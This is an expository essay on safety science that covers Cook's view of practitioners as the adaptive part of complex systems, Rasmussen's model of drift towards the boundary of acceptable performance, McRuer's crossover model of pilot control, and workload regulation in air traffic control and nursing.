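# Human practitioners as the adaptive part of complex systems

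## The claim that people are the adaptive part of a system

Hospitals, airports, power stations and large software services rely on plans such as staffing rules, procedures, schedules and automatic safeguards. Conditions depart from these plans every day, and the people at work adjust to compensate. Ergonomists, who study how people work with equipment and organisations, have written about this since the 1950s. Richard Cook, an American physician and safety researcher, put the idea most boldly. He held that practitioners are the part of a complex system that adapts, and that their adapting creates its safety. Designers who accept this claim will build equipment and rules that help people adjust, while those who reject it will try to leave people as little to adjust as possible. Organisations that put people in charge of AI systems now face the same choice.

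For example, Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, describe an anaesthetist in charge of a team of four, three of them residents in training, on an ordinary weekend in a large hospital. Five emergency operations were waiting, four in one building and one in another. The nurses and technicians in the main suite could run only two rooms at once. Surgeons complained that their cases were becoming more urgent with the delay, and a nurse insisted that the operation in the other building go first. The hospital was also a major trauma centre, so the team had to be able to start a large emergency operation at less than ten minutes' notice, and the general rule was to keep an anaesthetist free for it.

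She committed everyone, including herself. For what looked like about an hour, nobody would be free to anaesthetise a trauma patient or go to a cardiac arrest elsewhere in the hospital. Her decision was defensible, since no trauma alert had come in, most trauma arrived in the late evening or early morning, and clearing the backlog now would free the team before then. Trauma that needed immediate surgery reached this hospital once or twice a week. None came during the gap, the team finished all the operations, and many people at the hospital regarded the episode as typical.

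She was a practitioner, a person who works directly on the hazardous or productive process, as nurses, pilots, controllers and on-call engineers do. Cook and Woods, borrowing from the psychologist James Reason, call this position the sharp end. The blunt end is the managers, designers and regulators who set the practitioners' resources and constraints. Here the blunt end had fixed the size of the team and taken on the trauma commitment, and the sharp end had to reconcile the two.

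She was also a first-line manager, the manager closest to the work, who assigns people and tasks during the shift, like a charge nurse or control tower supervisor. The border between the sharp and blunt ends is blurred at this level. Cook and Woods put nursing managers at the blunt end, while Cook later named first-line management alongside practitioners among the people who adapt. The useful test here is whether someone can move people and tasks while the work is going on.

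### Cook's argument

Cook's short treatise, written in 1998 and revised in 2000, consists of eighteen numbered propositions, most of them a paragraph long, drawn from clinical experience and from research by Cook and others. It reports no data of its own, and its two footnotes contain a pair of anthropological references and a remark about human cognition. Much of the reasoning about people already appears in the 1994 chapter, with cases and citations, so that chapter is a better starting point for readers who want evidence. The treatise also found readers far from medicine. The Kitchen Soap blogger (2011), who had persuaded Cook to let the book *Web Operations* include it, thought Cook's field close to mandatory reading for anyone who builds systems of people and technology. This suggests that engineers recognised their own work in the treatise, which lends its claims some support but doesn't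 test them.

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook argues that dangerous systems accumulate layers of defence, so a catastrophe happens only when several small faults combine. Small faults are always present, because removing them all costs too much and because it is hard to tell beforehand which ones will matter. Every such system therefore runs partly broken. Cook credits the rarity of accidents first to engineered safeguards, which stop most sequences of failure early. Most of those that reach daily operations also stop there, usually because practitioners intervene.

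He then describes the work of the people who stop failures. They have to keep up production and prevent failure at the same time, but outsiders tend to notice only production while things go well and only prevention after an accident. They act under uncertainty, so every action is a gamble, even when it turns out well. They also settle priorities that the organisation has left open. A hospital can promise prompt surgery, a ready trauma team and economical staffing without ranking the three, but an anaesthetist with five patients waiting has to rank them by deciding who goes where.

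Cook concludes from this that practitioners and first-line managers adapt the system, often from one moment to the next, to get the most production with the fewest accidents. He lists four kinds of adaptation, including shielding vulnerable parts and arranging early warning of trouble. By adapting the system, they keep it within the boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which they may lose control and harm may follow. This boundary is central to the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's model of work under pressure. Most of the time, people adapt by choosing from a stock of well-rehearsed routines, but occasionally they invent a new response.

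Cook adds that people can only stay clear of the boundary if they know where it lies, which they learn from close contact with failure. Because a very reliable system gives them little such contact, and trainees replace experts who leave, an organisation can gradually lose its capacity to adapt.

### What would have to be true

Stated as broadly as this, the claim risks absorbing any evidence at all. If nothing went wrong, people must have adapted. To be worth testing it has to commit itself to something, and four things seem necessary:

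- Plans fail to fit conditions often, in routine operation as well as in emergencies.
- Practitioners' own changes close the gaps, so that performance suffers when they stop making them.
- Those changes prevent more harm than they cause.
- No other part of the system could do the same job at the same speed.

A work-to-rule, a union tactic in which workers follow every rule exactly, is a crude natural experiment on whether performance suffers when people stop adjusting. Cook and Woods note that the extra steps slow the system until it no longer functions. This is good evidence that output depends on people departing from the rules, but weak evidence about safety, because a system that has almost stopped producing no longer faces most of its usual risks.

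Whether adaptation does more good than harm is much harder to settle, and the obvious statistics count against Cook's view. Surveys of anaesthetic incidents attribute between 70% and 82% of them to the human element, and aviation surveys attribute more than 70% to the crew. Cook and Woods answer that a practitioner is close to every accident and so is always available to blame, and that investigators who trace causes backwards tend to stop when they reach a person. Both points are fair, but practitioners are also present at every success, so their presence alone doesn't justify blame or credit. Cases would help if they were detailed enough to show what the practitioner changed and what would otherwise have happened.

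One of the 1994 cases comes close. During heart surgery, a pump that the staff had assembled wrongly let a powerful drug for lowering blood pressure run freely into the patient. The pump's alarm message suggested that no drug was flowing. The physicians switched the pump off, but this did not stop the flow, and the patient's blood pressure kept falling. Without finding the cause, they gave the right drugs to raise the pressure and quickly moved the patient onto bypass. The patient came to no lasting harm. The practitioners rescued the patient from a fault they had set up themselves, on a device whose misleading display made the fault hard to find. The case therefore belongs in a tally of human error as well as a tally of human adaptation.

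Cook and Woods wrote in 1994 that only human operators could be expected to have the flexibility and judgement that complex systems require. But they added in a footnote that practitioners need not be human, and that the same analysis could apply to machine expert systems and mixed teams. Cook's claim that the adaptive part is human therefore depends on what machines could do when he wrote, and it could become false.

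### One act, four names

The test also needs a definition of adaptation that doesn't depend on how things turned out. An adaptation is a change people make in their own work to meet conditions the plan or procedure did not fit. The anaesthetist's decision qualifies because the plan assumed a spare colleague and the waiting list left her without one. A workaround is an adaptation that bypasses an obstacle in a tool or procedure and leaves the obstacle in place. Her decision was also a workaround, since she bypassed the rule about keeping someone free without changing it. A violation is a knowing departure from a rule, and Cook and Woods write that she violated policy.

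Error is different, because the outcome is part of its meaning. According to Cook and Woods, people who attribute an outcome to human error judge both that the performance just before it was unambiguously flawed and that it led directly to the outcome. If a trauma patient had arrived in that hour and died waiting, reviewers could easily have called her decision an error, because she had broken a rule and a patient had died. If she had instead held someone back, no trauma patient had come, and one of the five had developed a complication in the queue, reviewers might have called that decision the error. She would have known exactly the same things when she decided in either case.

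One act can satisfy several of these definitions, and which word people use depends largely on the outcome. If the act turns out well, people may not notice it, and those who do call it resourcefulness.

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how events ended to exaggerate how foreseeable the ending was. Baruch Fischhoff, who described it in the 1970s, found that it persisted even when he warned people to guard against it. Cook and Woods report a 1990 experiment in which Robert Caplan and colleagues tested a related effect, the influence of outcomes on judgements of care. They gave two groups of anaesthesiologists the same descriptions of anaesthesia cases, but randomly assigned the outcomes as bad or neutral. The reviewers consistently rated the care substandard when the outcome was bad and acceptable when it was neutral.

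Cook and Woods conclude that for scientists and investigators there is no such thing as human error. That claim goes further than the evidence requires and is inconsistent with their own practice. They still identify process defects, which are departures from a standard for how to solve a problem, and they separate these from outcome failures because either can occur without the other. To find process defects, they favour asking comparable practitioners what they would have concluded and done at each point, while taking care that knowledge of the outcome does not influence the answers. Such reviews can be harsh. In another of the 1994 cases, a diabetic patient had a heart attack around the time of emergency surgery, and senior anaesthetists severely criticised a colleague for treating each problem separately and missing how they interacted. Cook and Woods admit that hindsight probably affected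 this review too. Even so, calling an action an adaptation does not excuse it, because people can adapt badly and be judged fairly on what they knew at the time.

### From prescribed work to work as imagined

The vocabulary for the gap between plan and practice predates Cook and began in French. Daniellou (2005), in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, traces it to problems with the aptitude tests that psychologists at a French research centre used to select adults for training courses. André Ombredane, a neuropsychologist, and Jean-Marie Faverge, a statistician, found that the tests did not match the demands of the real jobs. Ombredane and Faverge (1955), in *L'analyse du travail*, based a method on this mismatch. The analyst had to study both what the task requires (the What) and how particular workers actually meet those requirements (the How). They also saw that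 the requirements vary as the work goes on, and that workers have to develop their own cues to track the variation.

Much of the book came from lectures Faverge gave in Brussels in 1953 and 1954. According to Karnas and Salengros (2014), in *El análisis del trabajo treinta años después de Ombredane y Faverge*, a republished conference paper from 1985, Faverge was scathing about analysts who broke a job down into aptitudes or learned about it only by questioning executives. Karnas and Salengros's own study of a bank shows what such analysts would miss. The number of clerks on duty each day depended on an experienced employee's forecast of incoming orders. The employee knew the likely volume precisely but deliberately overstated it for quiet days and understated it for busy ones. Many clerks could then leave early on quiet days and make up the hours when the load was heavy, which gave the bank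 a steadier workload and the clerks free time. People at work also adapt for their own benefit, and Cook's formula of more production and fewer accidents doesn't account for gains like the clerks' free time.

*Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, gives several reasons why planners can't simply prescribe the work correctly. Workers differ from one another and change their own strategies, the environment fluctuates, random events call for responses outside the prescribed framework, and planners sometimes lack correct knowledge of the conditions in which others will do the task. Better planning could reduce the last problem but would do little about random events. The article also describes the prescribed task as the central reference even for workers who transform it, which is a useful caution against dismissing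 procedures as fiction.

Steven Shorrock, an ergonomist quoted in Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019), credits the 1955 book with the terms *travail prescrit* (prescribed work) and *travail réalisé* (realised work), though he says the distinction arguably goes back to 1940s studies of aircraft accidents and cockpit design. The usual English terms are now "work as imagined", which is how planners and designers believe work happens, and "work as done", which is how it actually happens. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done*, Hollnagel points out that somebody always has to imagine work to plan or improve it, so imagining it is not a fault in itself. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams likewise compare the two in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done* without insisting that either is right.

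The English pair covers more than the French one. A prescription is a rule or plan that someone has issued, while imagined work is whatever people believe about the work, including what they expect of their own next shift. The two can differ, which is one reason Shorrock lists prescribed and imagined work separately. In the weekend hospital, the policy prescribed a free anaesthetist, but many of the staff thought a weekend without one was typical. Colleagues who pictured her afternoon would have been roughly right, but an administrator who relied on the policy would have believed that the hospital could take a trauma patient within ten minutes.

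## The pressures that push work towards its limits

Jens Rasmussen developed his model to explain how practice can move as far from policy as it had in the weekend hospital without anyone deciding that it should. He began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Over several decades, he and his colleagues often found that when they made one part of a system safer, people adapted in ways nobody had predicted and offset the gain. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he therefore stopped describing work as a sequence of tasks and errors and tried to describe the pressures that shape it.

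### Three boundaries and two gradients

Every job leaves people some freedom in how they do it. Two nurses can meet the same targets using different methods and doing tasks in a different order. Rasmussen calls the range of workable choices a space of possibilities. One can picture it as an enclosed field, with a point that marks how a team currently works.

Three boundaries enclose the field. Past the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the organisation can afford. Past the boundary of unacceptable workload, it takes more effort than people can or will give. Past the boundary of acceptable performance, people may lose control of the process. The distance from the point to this last boundary is the margin.

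Rasmussen then adds two gradients, which are slopes along which work becomes cheaper or easier. Managers normally supply the cost gradient through production pressure, the push to deliver more, faster or more cheaply with the resources at hand. This moves work away from economic failure. Workers find the effort gradient themselves by discovering less tiring ways to do things, which moves work away from overload. Neither gradient leads away from the boundary of acceptable performance, so work can drift towards it without anyone intending it.

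Conditions change from day to day, so people keep varying how they work. Rasmussen likens these local experiments to "Brownian movements", the random jostling of molecules in a gas. But the variations take on an overall direction because people tend to repeat whatever saved time or money. Rasmussen thinks the result is "very likely" a systematic migration towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Many safety researchers call this drift, a gradual movement of normal practice through steps that each seem reasonable.

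Safety campaigns can supply a counter gradient that pushes the work back. Rasmussen thought this struggle would never end, because a campaign works only while it keeps up the pressure. People also have to act on where they believe the boundary is. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a blog post that compares Rasmussen's ideas with those of David Woods, explains that the diagram has a second, perceived boundary because nobody knows exactly where the real one lies.

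Hollnagel's (2009) efficiency-thoroughness trade-off describes a single step of this movement. People can seldom be as quick and as careful as they would like, because time spent checking is time not spent producing. They check less when demands for output dominate and slow down when demands for safety dominate. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes a case that fits. Staff anaesthetised a surgical patient who would need an intensive care bed afterwards, expecting another patient to move out of one in time. The other patient deteriorated and kept the bed, so the staff cancelled the operation with their own patient already under anaesthetic. Waiting for the bed would have been more thorough, but starting early had become routine, presumably because it usually worked. Hollnagel's principle allows for a shift towards either speed or care, and Rasmussen's gradients are meant to explain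 why people choose speed more often.

### Why layers of defence hide the movement

Rasmussen saw a drawback in the layers of defence that Cook describes. Someone who breaches one layer saves time or money immediately, while the remaining layers prevent any visible harm. People may not even notice the breach, and they have little reason to reverse it.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) contains a hypothetical example from aviation. Operators want aircraft to spend less time on the runway, so in clear, dry weather they let an automatic guidance function run longer before it disengages, or tolerate larger deviations from the intended path. Either change breaks a condition in the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. But more aircraft get through and nothing goes wrong, so nobody perceives a violation. The operators can loosen several safeguards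 this way without noticing that the risk is growing, because no incidents occur.

The layers also make each person's boundary depend on what other people have done. Rasmussen's example is the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. In his causal tree, the ship's stability was impaired because a shipyard had added equipment that increased its load, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, and passenger managers allowed excess numbers aboard. Operations managers had also transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, and the crew had to change their docking procedure because the berth differed from the one at Calais. Time pressure, standing orders and the crew's working patterns contributed to unsafe habits in port.

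Rasmussen describes all these people as trying to save costs within their own part of the business. How much extra weight a truck could safely carry depended partly on what the shipyard had already added, which a haulier had no practical way to know. An analyst can see how the decisions combined after the accident, but the people making them worked in separate departments and companies and saw only their own part.

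The tree is good evidence for this hidden dependence. It is weaker evidence for migration because it shows how the contributions combined but not how the margin shrank over time. Rasmussen also attributes the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl to migration under cost pressure. All of these cases come from court reports on accidents, so the comparison leaves out companies that felt the same pressure but never had a disaster.

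### A numerical illustration

Rasmussen's diagram has no units, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a team works 10 units from the boundary. Pressure to cut costs and effort moves it 0.5 units closer each week, and a safety campaign moves it back 0.2. The team drifts 0.3 units closer each week and reaches the boundary after about 33 weeks.

If the work also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 unit a week, the random movement in an ordinary week is about three times as large as the drift, so the team would have trouble noticing any trend. But drift grows in proportion to time, while random movement grows only with the square root of time, so after about 11 weeks the accumulated drift is larger.

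If the movement is continuous, the average time to the boundary is still 33 weeks, but the standard deviation is 19 weeks. About one team in nine would cross by week 15, while one in seven would still be safe after a year. The lucky teams could cite a clean record even though they worked under the same pressures as the others.

The table compares this starting case with three changes.

| Case | Average time to the boundary | Chance of crossing within a year |
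|---|---|---|
| Margin 10, net drift 0.3 | 33 weeks | 86% |
| Margin 20, net drift 0.3 | 67 weeks | 34% |
| Margin 10, counter-pressure raised to 0.5, so no net drift | no finite average | 17% |
| Margin 20, pressure raised to 0.8, so net drift 0.6 | 33 weeks | 96% |

Doubling the margin doubles the average time to crossing and makes early crossings much rarer, but the drift continues, so the team still crosses eventually. Stopping the drift protects the team better over the first year than doubling the margin does, although chance alone can still carry it over the boundary. In the last case, managers treat the extra margin as room for more output, the pressure rises accordingly, and the average time falls back to 33 weeks. Chance also matters less when the drift is stronger, so more teams cross within the year than in the starting case.

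### Spare capacity does not stay spare

According to the law of stretched systems, when an improvement or a new technology creates slack, managers and workers usually use it up by stretching the system to produce more. Cook and Rasmussen quote the law from Hirschhorn as "every system always operates at its capacity".

In their example, managers used modern management techniques and information systems to run hospitals more efficiently, but this removed the buffers that used to absorb surges in demand. In one large American hospital, a patient had to wait in the operating room after surgery because the recovery room was full. One of the recovery room patients needed an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was still occupied by a man waiting for a relative to take him home. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks.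 Nurses and administrators coped by matching the expected end of each operation with an expected discharge, and the hospital created a new nursing post to manage beds centrally. These changes kept patients moving but did not restore the buffers.

Running a hospital this way makes financial sense because it spreads fixed costs over more patients. But the "always" in the law is too strong, since Cook and Rasmussen themselves describe commercial aviation and nuclear power as fields where organisations keep their limits relatively fixed, usually under regulators' oversight. The law is better read as describing a strong tendency where nobody protects spare capacity.

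Cook and Rasmussen also add a marginal boundary to the model to explain how people can use up a safety margin. This boundary is a limit that an organisation sets for itself, short of the real one. When people cross it and nothing bad happens, the organisation may come to accept this and move the limit closer to the real one. Long periods without accidents can therefore make an accident more likely. A painful, well-publicised accident usually moves the limit sharply back.

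### Whether the model predicts anything

Morrison and Wears (2017) turned this verbal account into a computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*. They used system dynamics, which represents a system as quantities that build up or run down and affect one another through feedback. They assumed that pressure for better performance makes the boundary of acceptable performance drift, so the organisation ends up working at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. This is closer to the 2005 version, with its movable limit, than to the 1997 one. The simulation reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described in a variety of scenarios, and further runs suggested some ways to make the system safer.

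This result shows that the account is coherent, since its assumptions generate the drift it is supposed to explain. It is not independent evidence that organisations drift, because Morrison and Wears built those assumptions from Rasmussen's account. In *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster*, Cooke (2001) claimed less for a similar simulation of a fatal mine explosion. He wrote that its value lay in capturing a "mental model" of the safety system that experts could then discuss.

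*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a stronger claim, that migration towards higher risk is predictable and therefore manageable. Even if the direction is predictable, the timing isn't. Rasmussen compared his approach to thermodynamics, which describes a gas by its overall conditions instead of following each molecule. But physicists can measure a gas's temperature and pressure, and Rasmussen had no equivalent measurements for an organisation. Without them it is too easy to fit the model to any history, because an accident can be attributed to the gradients and a safe decade to the counter gradient. He also argued that if someone had prevented the particular cause of an accident, another cause would very likely have released it later. That may often be true, but nobody can check what would have happened.

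The model makes one testable prediction, that work will move towards the boundary when an organisation loses resources and nothing else changes. *On the Edge*, a field study of two plants with contrasting reputations for safety, supports this. The plant with the better reputation moved towards what the study calls the safety border after a significant cut in resources. The plant responded by changing its behaviour and capabilities, and the study concludes that drift need not end in catastrophe. Two plants are a small sample, but the study suggests that people who notice they are nearing the boundary may push back without waiting for a campaign, a possibility the 1997 model leaves in the background.

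Researchers could collect much more evidence of this kind. As the Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 5* (2022) points out, the pressures are always present, so an organisation can study them in everyday operations without waiting for an accident. Measuring how much margin remains is harder.

### Finding the boundary before an accident

According to Cook and Rasmussen, only accidents give unambiguous information about where the boundary lies. Brooker (2014), applying the model to software operations, adds that the boundary is not a single clean line. Woods prefers the term "envelope", which has several boundaries, like the limits on an aircraft's lowest speed, highest speed and altitude. Engineers know a good deal about those limits before an aircraft carries passengers, so Cook and Rasmussen's claim can't hold for every system.

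Rasmussen's answer depended on the hazard. In power stations and chemical plants, where the processes are well understood and designers have built in multiple technical defences, analysts can work out the conditions for safe operation in advance. Staff can check during operation that each defence still meets those conditions. He regarded the problem as unsolved for less structured work, which surely includes a busy weekend in an operating suite.

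Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tried to measure drift in running software. He looked at retries, the repeated attempts a program makes when another program fails to respond. A retry can rescue a failed request, but it also adds load. In two test runs, retries made up 16.67% of attempts, against a limit of 50%. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and risen to it in the other, so a single reading would not have shown the difference. When he lowered the limits to 20% in the calculation for the second run, the computed distance to the nearest limit fell from 1.394 to 0.193, although the software's behaviour had not changed.

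Measurements can also go out of date. Krasnovsky's tests included splitting, replacing and merging components, as engineers do in practice. A monitor that kept the original list of components could give an answer in only 129 of 362 assessments, and 48 of those answers were wrong about whether the software was within its limits. Monitors that followed the changes gave 304 answers, all correct.

All of these distances are measured to limits that people had declared. Krasnovsky has not established that crossing those limits leads to service failure, or validated the projected paths as forecasts. His method also leaves out organisational pressures. In Cook and Rasmussen's terms, he has found a way to track movement towards the marginal boundary. This can help an engineer decide whether to pause a series of changes, but the location of the real boundary remains unknown.

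### Rasmussen's remedy

Rasmussen wanted organisations to identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to the people doing the work, and give those people a chance to learn to cope near them. A display might have made the boundary visible to the weekend anaesthetist by showing the hospital's ten-minute commitment to trauma patients alongside a running estimate of when the next colleague would be free.

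Rasmussen preferred this to wider margins mainly because he expected people to adapt by using up the extra room. He cites radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples, along with risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they accept. Once they have adapted, their safety depends on how well they can recover when something goes wrong. If the new design has also narrowed the zone in which recovery is possible, or made the loss of control more sudden, they may be worse off. He argued that working close to a known boundary could be both safer and more productive than relying on a large margin that might erode unpredictably.

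He offers this as a possibility and reports no trial comparing the two. In the numerical illustration, doubling the margin cut the chance of crossing within a year from 86% to 34%, so his case against wider margins depends on people using up most of the extra room. That is plausible where production pressure is strong and nobody guards the margin, but less plausible where a regulator guards it.

A visible boundary could also tempt people to work right beside it. With the random variation in the illustration and no drift, a team 1 unit from a perfectly known boundary would have about a 32% chance of crossing it in the next week, compared with about 0.3% for a team 3 units away. Knowing where the boundary is doesn't make it safe to work beside it unless people can also keep their movements small. Cook and Rasmussen describe stable high-risk systems that keep their movements small, but in 2005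 they found little or no work on how to reduce the size of the movements or establish where a system currently stands. Practice near the boundary also helps, because people who have rehearsed a loss of control, for instance in a simulator, have a better chance of stopping a small movement before it becomes a large one.

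## How one person adjusts from moment to moment

To keep its movements near the boundary small, a team needs its members to catch departures early. Each member does this by repeating a short loop. They expect the process to behave in a certain way, notice when it doesn't, choose a response, carry it out, and check whether it worked. Skilled people can complete the loop in under a second and often can't describe it afterwards.

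### Where the loop breaks

In the year after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, researchers watched nuclear operators deal with simulated faults in a full-scale training simulator. Woods and Hollnagel describe how one operator would go over to the reactor displays without any visible prompt. When the researchers asked why, they got only vague answers. He was responding to the clicking of mechanical counters that showed the positions of the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. The counters clicked whenever the rods moved, and he went to look when he heard clicks while the rods should have been still, or heard none while they should have been moving.

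Silence meant something to him only because he expected clicks. Someone with no expectation, or a wrong one, would have noticed nothing. Even people who expect the right thing can miss the difference because the room is noisy or they are busy elsewhere.

Later steps can fail too. In the heart surgery case with the wrongly assembled pump, switching the pump off was a sensible response that didn't work, and the physicians recovered from this because they kept checking the patient's blood pressure. The choice of response can also go wrong, either because no available response fits or because a familiar one comes to mind too quickly.

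Checking is hardest when effects arrive late. In an unfamiliar shower, for example, you turn the tap because the water is cold, feel no change, and turn it further. Then both turns take effect together and the water scalds you. For one kind of task, engineers have worked out how much delay a feedback loop like this can tolerate and what people do about the delay.

### The exact case: steering and tracking

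In 1930 two aeronautical researchers, W. L. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, judged a mathematical account of piloted flight almost impossible, because pilots would change their method to suit each aircraft and there were too many possible methods to analyse. The engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues later found a way round this problem. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) reviews some three decades of experiments and concludes that although the pilot's method changes with the aircraft, pilot and aircraft together behave in much the same way each time.

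In the basic experiment, a person watches a screen that shows only the error, the gap between a wandering target and the object they are controlling. They move a small stick to keep the error near zero. The controlled element is whatever links the stick to the object's movement, and the experimenters can change how it responds.

Engineers describe each part with a transfer function, which gives how much the part magnifies a wobble of a given frequency and how far it shifts the wobble in time. Yp is the person's transfer function and Yc is the controlled element's. Multiplying them gives the combined effect, and McRuer's crossover model gives this product as

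Yp(jω) · Yc(jω) ≈ ωc · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

The symbols have these meanings:

- ω is the frequency of the wobble in radians per second, where 2π radians make one full cycle.
- j is the square root of −1, which lets one expression carry both size and timing. Dividing by jω corresponds to adding a signal up over time, and multiplying by jω corresponds to taking its rate of change.
- τ is the effective delay in seconds, which includes the time the person's brain and muscles take to respond.
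- e^(−jωτ) shifts the signal later by τ without changing its size.
- ωc is the crossover frequency, at which the combined magnification is exactly 1.

The magnification at frequency ω is ωc/ω. It is well above 1 for wobbles much slower than ωc, so the person cancels most of the error, and well below 1 for much faster wobbles, where corrections make little difference. A higher ωc therefore gives closer tracking, but delay limits how high it can be. At the crossover frequency, dividing by jω puts the correction a quarter of a cycle late, and the delay adds a further ωcτ radians. If the total reaches half a cycle, each correction pushes the same way as the error it was meant to cancel, as in the shower, and the oscillation sustains itself. To avoid this, ωcτ must stay below π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, this limits ωc to less than about 7.9 radians per second, or one and a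 quarter cycles per second.

Dividing the model by Yc gives what the person has to supply, which the table shows for three simple controlled elements. K is a constant for the stick's sensitivity, and s is the general symbol that becomes jω for a steady wobble. The delays come from McRuer and Krendel's example recordings.

| Yc | What the stick sets | Yp the person must supply | Delay in the example |
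|---|---|---|---|
| K | Position | (ωc/K) · e^(−jωτ) / (jω) | 0.18 s |
| K/s | Speed | (ωc/K) · e^(−jωτ) | 0.14 s |
| K/s² | Acceleration | (ωc/K) · jω · e^(−jωτ) | 0.43 s |

With Yc = K, the object follows the stick directly, as a cursor follows a mouse. The person has to add up the error over time, which builds the correction for as long as the error persists and smooths out quick wobbles. With Yc = K/s, the stick sets how fast the object moves, as a steering wheel sets how fast a car's heading changes. The equipment now does the adding, so the person only has to respond in proportion to the error. The recording for this case shows a professional instructor pilot doing almost exactly that, with stick movements that look like a delayed copy of the error.

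With Yc = K/s², the stick sets acceleration. A spacecraft without automatic damping behaves this way. A push starts it turning, and it keeps turning until the pilot pushes back. The equipment integrates the stick input twice, and the person has to cancel one of those integrations by responding to how fast the error is changing. They have to start braking before the error reaches zero, a kind of anticipation engineers call lead.

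### Why anticipation is tiring

According to McRuer and Krendel, lead lengthens the person's delay, makes their control more erratic, raises their workload and worsens pilots' ratings of the aircraft. In measurements more formal than the example recordings, the delay was 0.18 seconds for K/s and 0.33 seconds for K/s². People compensated by lowering their crossover frequency from 4.75 to 3.25 radians per second. In McRuer and Krendel's approximate formula, the typical error varies as 1/ωc, so this should increase the error by nearly half. Despite the lower crossover frequency, ωcτ rose from 0.86 to 1.07, closer to the limit of 1.57.

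The object also keeps coasting after the stick returns to the centre, so the person can't look away for long. A third round of adding up in the equipment would make the object even harder to control, because the person would have to respond to the acceleration of the error. McRuer and Krendel say this is extremely difficult and that nobody can keep it up for long.

One experiment measured the effort by giving pilots a second control task that was unstable, so its error grew unless they kept correcting it. The equipment made this task harder while the error on the main task stayed below a set level, and easier when the main error grew. The difficulty eventually settled at a level that showed how much capacity the main task left free, and this level agreed closely with the pilots' ratings of the main task. Two aircraft could therefore show the same tracking error but leave their pilots with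 very different amounts of spare capacity for anything unexpected.

### How far the model reaches

The equation holds only for frequencies around ωc and, as *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) notes, for tasks with a single control loop. The measurements came from practised, motivated people who gave a steady task their full attention. The model describes the behaviour people settle into but not how they reach it. In 1974 McRuer and Krendel thought the rules by which pilots switch methods after a sudden change in the aircraft were still poorly understood. Tohidi and Yildiz (2022), in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, have since built a model that adapts towards crossover behaviour when the system's properties are uncertain, and tested its predictions against experimental data. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) adds that models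 of this family represent a person's control behaviour and make little attempt to represent their psychology.

Nobody can write down Yc for a hospital ward. A charge nurse has several goals rather than a single error to keep at zero, and she can change those goals during the shift. The equation therefore applies only to steering and tracking, but two of the findings probably apply more widely.

A person's method can't be described apart from their equipment. The same pilot responded to the error itself on one device and to its rate of change on another, so a designer who alters the device also alters the pilot's behaviour. McRuer and Krendel report that a pilot's control varied widely from run to run at low frequencies, where it hardly affected the result, but varied little around the crossover frequency. In *Objective Evaluation of Human Manual Control Adaptation Boundaries Using a Cybernetic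 Approach*, Lu likewise found that people's performance and control behaviour were most sensitive to changes in the equipment in that region. If other work is similar, a supervisor who sees staff doing a job in different ways should ask whether the differences affect the result before treating them as poor control.

### Changing the method to hold the workload

Air traffic controllers have some control over their workload, unlike a person in a tracking experiment, who can't ask the target to slow down. J. C. Sperandio, a French ergonomist, studied controllers in experiments published from 1971 onwards. Ergonomists at the time tried to measure how much workload a task imposed. Sperandio objected that workload also depends on the method a controller chooses, and that controllers change their method when the workload rises. Because workload and method affect each other, measuring only the workload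 misses how controllers adapt.

*Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load* (Sperandio, 1978) summarises how air traffic controllers changed their methods as traffic grew. With few aircraft to bring in, controllers planned a direct route for each, taking its speed and performance into account. As traffic increased, they put aircraft on standard routes at similar speeds, which left fewer variables to consider per aircraft. In heavier traffic still, they could stack aircraft in holding patterns and release them in turn.

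In an invented example, a controller who tracks eight variables for each of three aircraft has 24 things to keep in mind. If she cuts this to three variables each, she can handle eight aircraft with the same 24. Her workload looks level although traffic has nearly tripled. The aircraft stay safely apart but fly longer routes and wait more, so much of the burden falls on airlines and passengers. A manager who looked only at her workload would not see that she could no longer use the methods that give aircraft shorter routes and less waiting. If traffic outgrows the simpler methods too, she can only delay or refuse aircraft.

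The exact sequence of methods is specific to the kind of control Sperandio studied. *Flight to the Future* (National Academies, 1997) warns that workload has to be examined separately for different sectors and types of control. But the general pattern has some laboratory support. *Operator Strategies Under Varying Conditions of Workload* (Arnegard, 1991) found that people gradually developed a strategy for one of their tasks, resource management, that let them cope with high workload more efficiently. The strategy was also associated with errors of complacency. Such errors would be expected if a simpler method works by ignoring things that usually don't matter, because one of those things will eventually matter.

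### Protecting the main task

People can also keep the same method and try harder. In 1997, the British psychologist Robert Hockey described how this affects the rest of their work. In his compensatory control account, a lower loop handles familiar tasks automatically and with little effort. When an effort monitor detects that demands exceed what this loop can handle, a supervisory controller takes over. It can increase effort to maintain performance, or it can lower the goal.

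People who choose to work harder usually protect the main task, but they neglect side tasks, fall back on simpler methods and show physical signs of strain. Afterwards they are tired and tend to prefer whatever takes the least effort, even if it is riskier. A nurse on a bad shift might give every drug on time but stop updating the notes, miss her break and skip a minor check in the last hour. An audit of drug times would find nothing wrong. As 1cademy's *Compensatory Control Model*, a short summary of the theory, points out, effort is limited, so the main task may also suffer if the stress lasts long enough.

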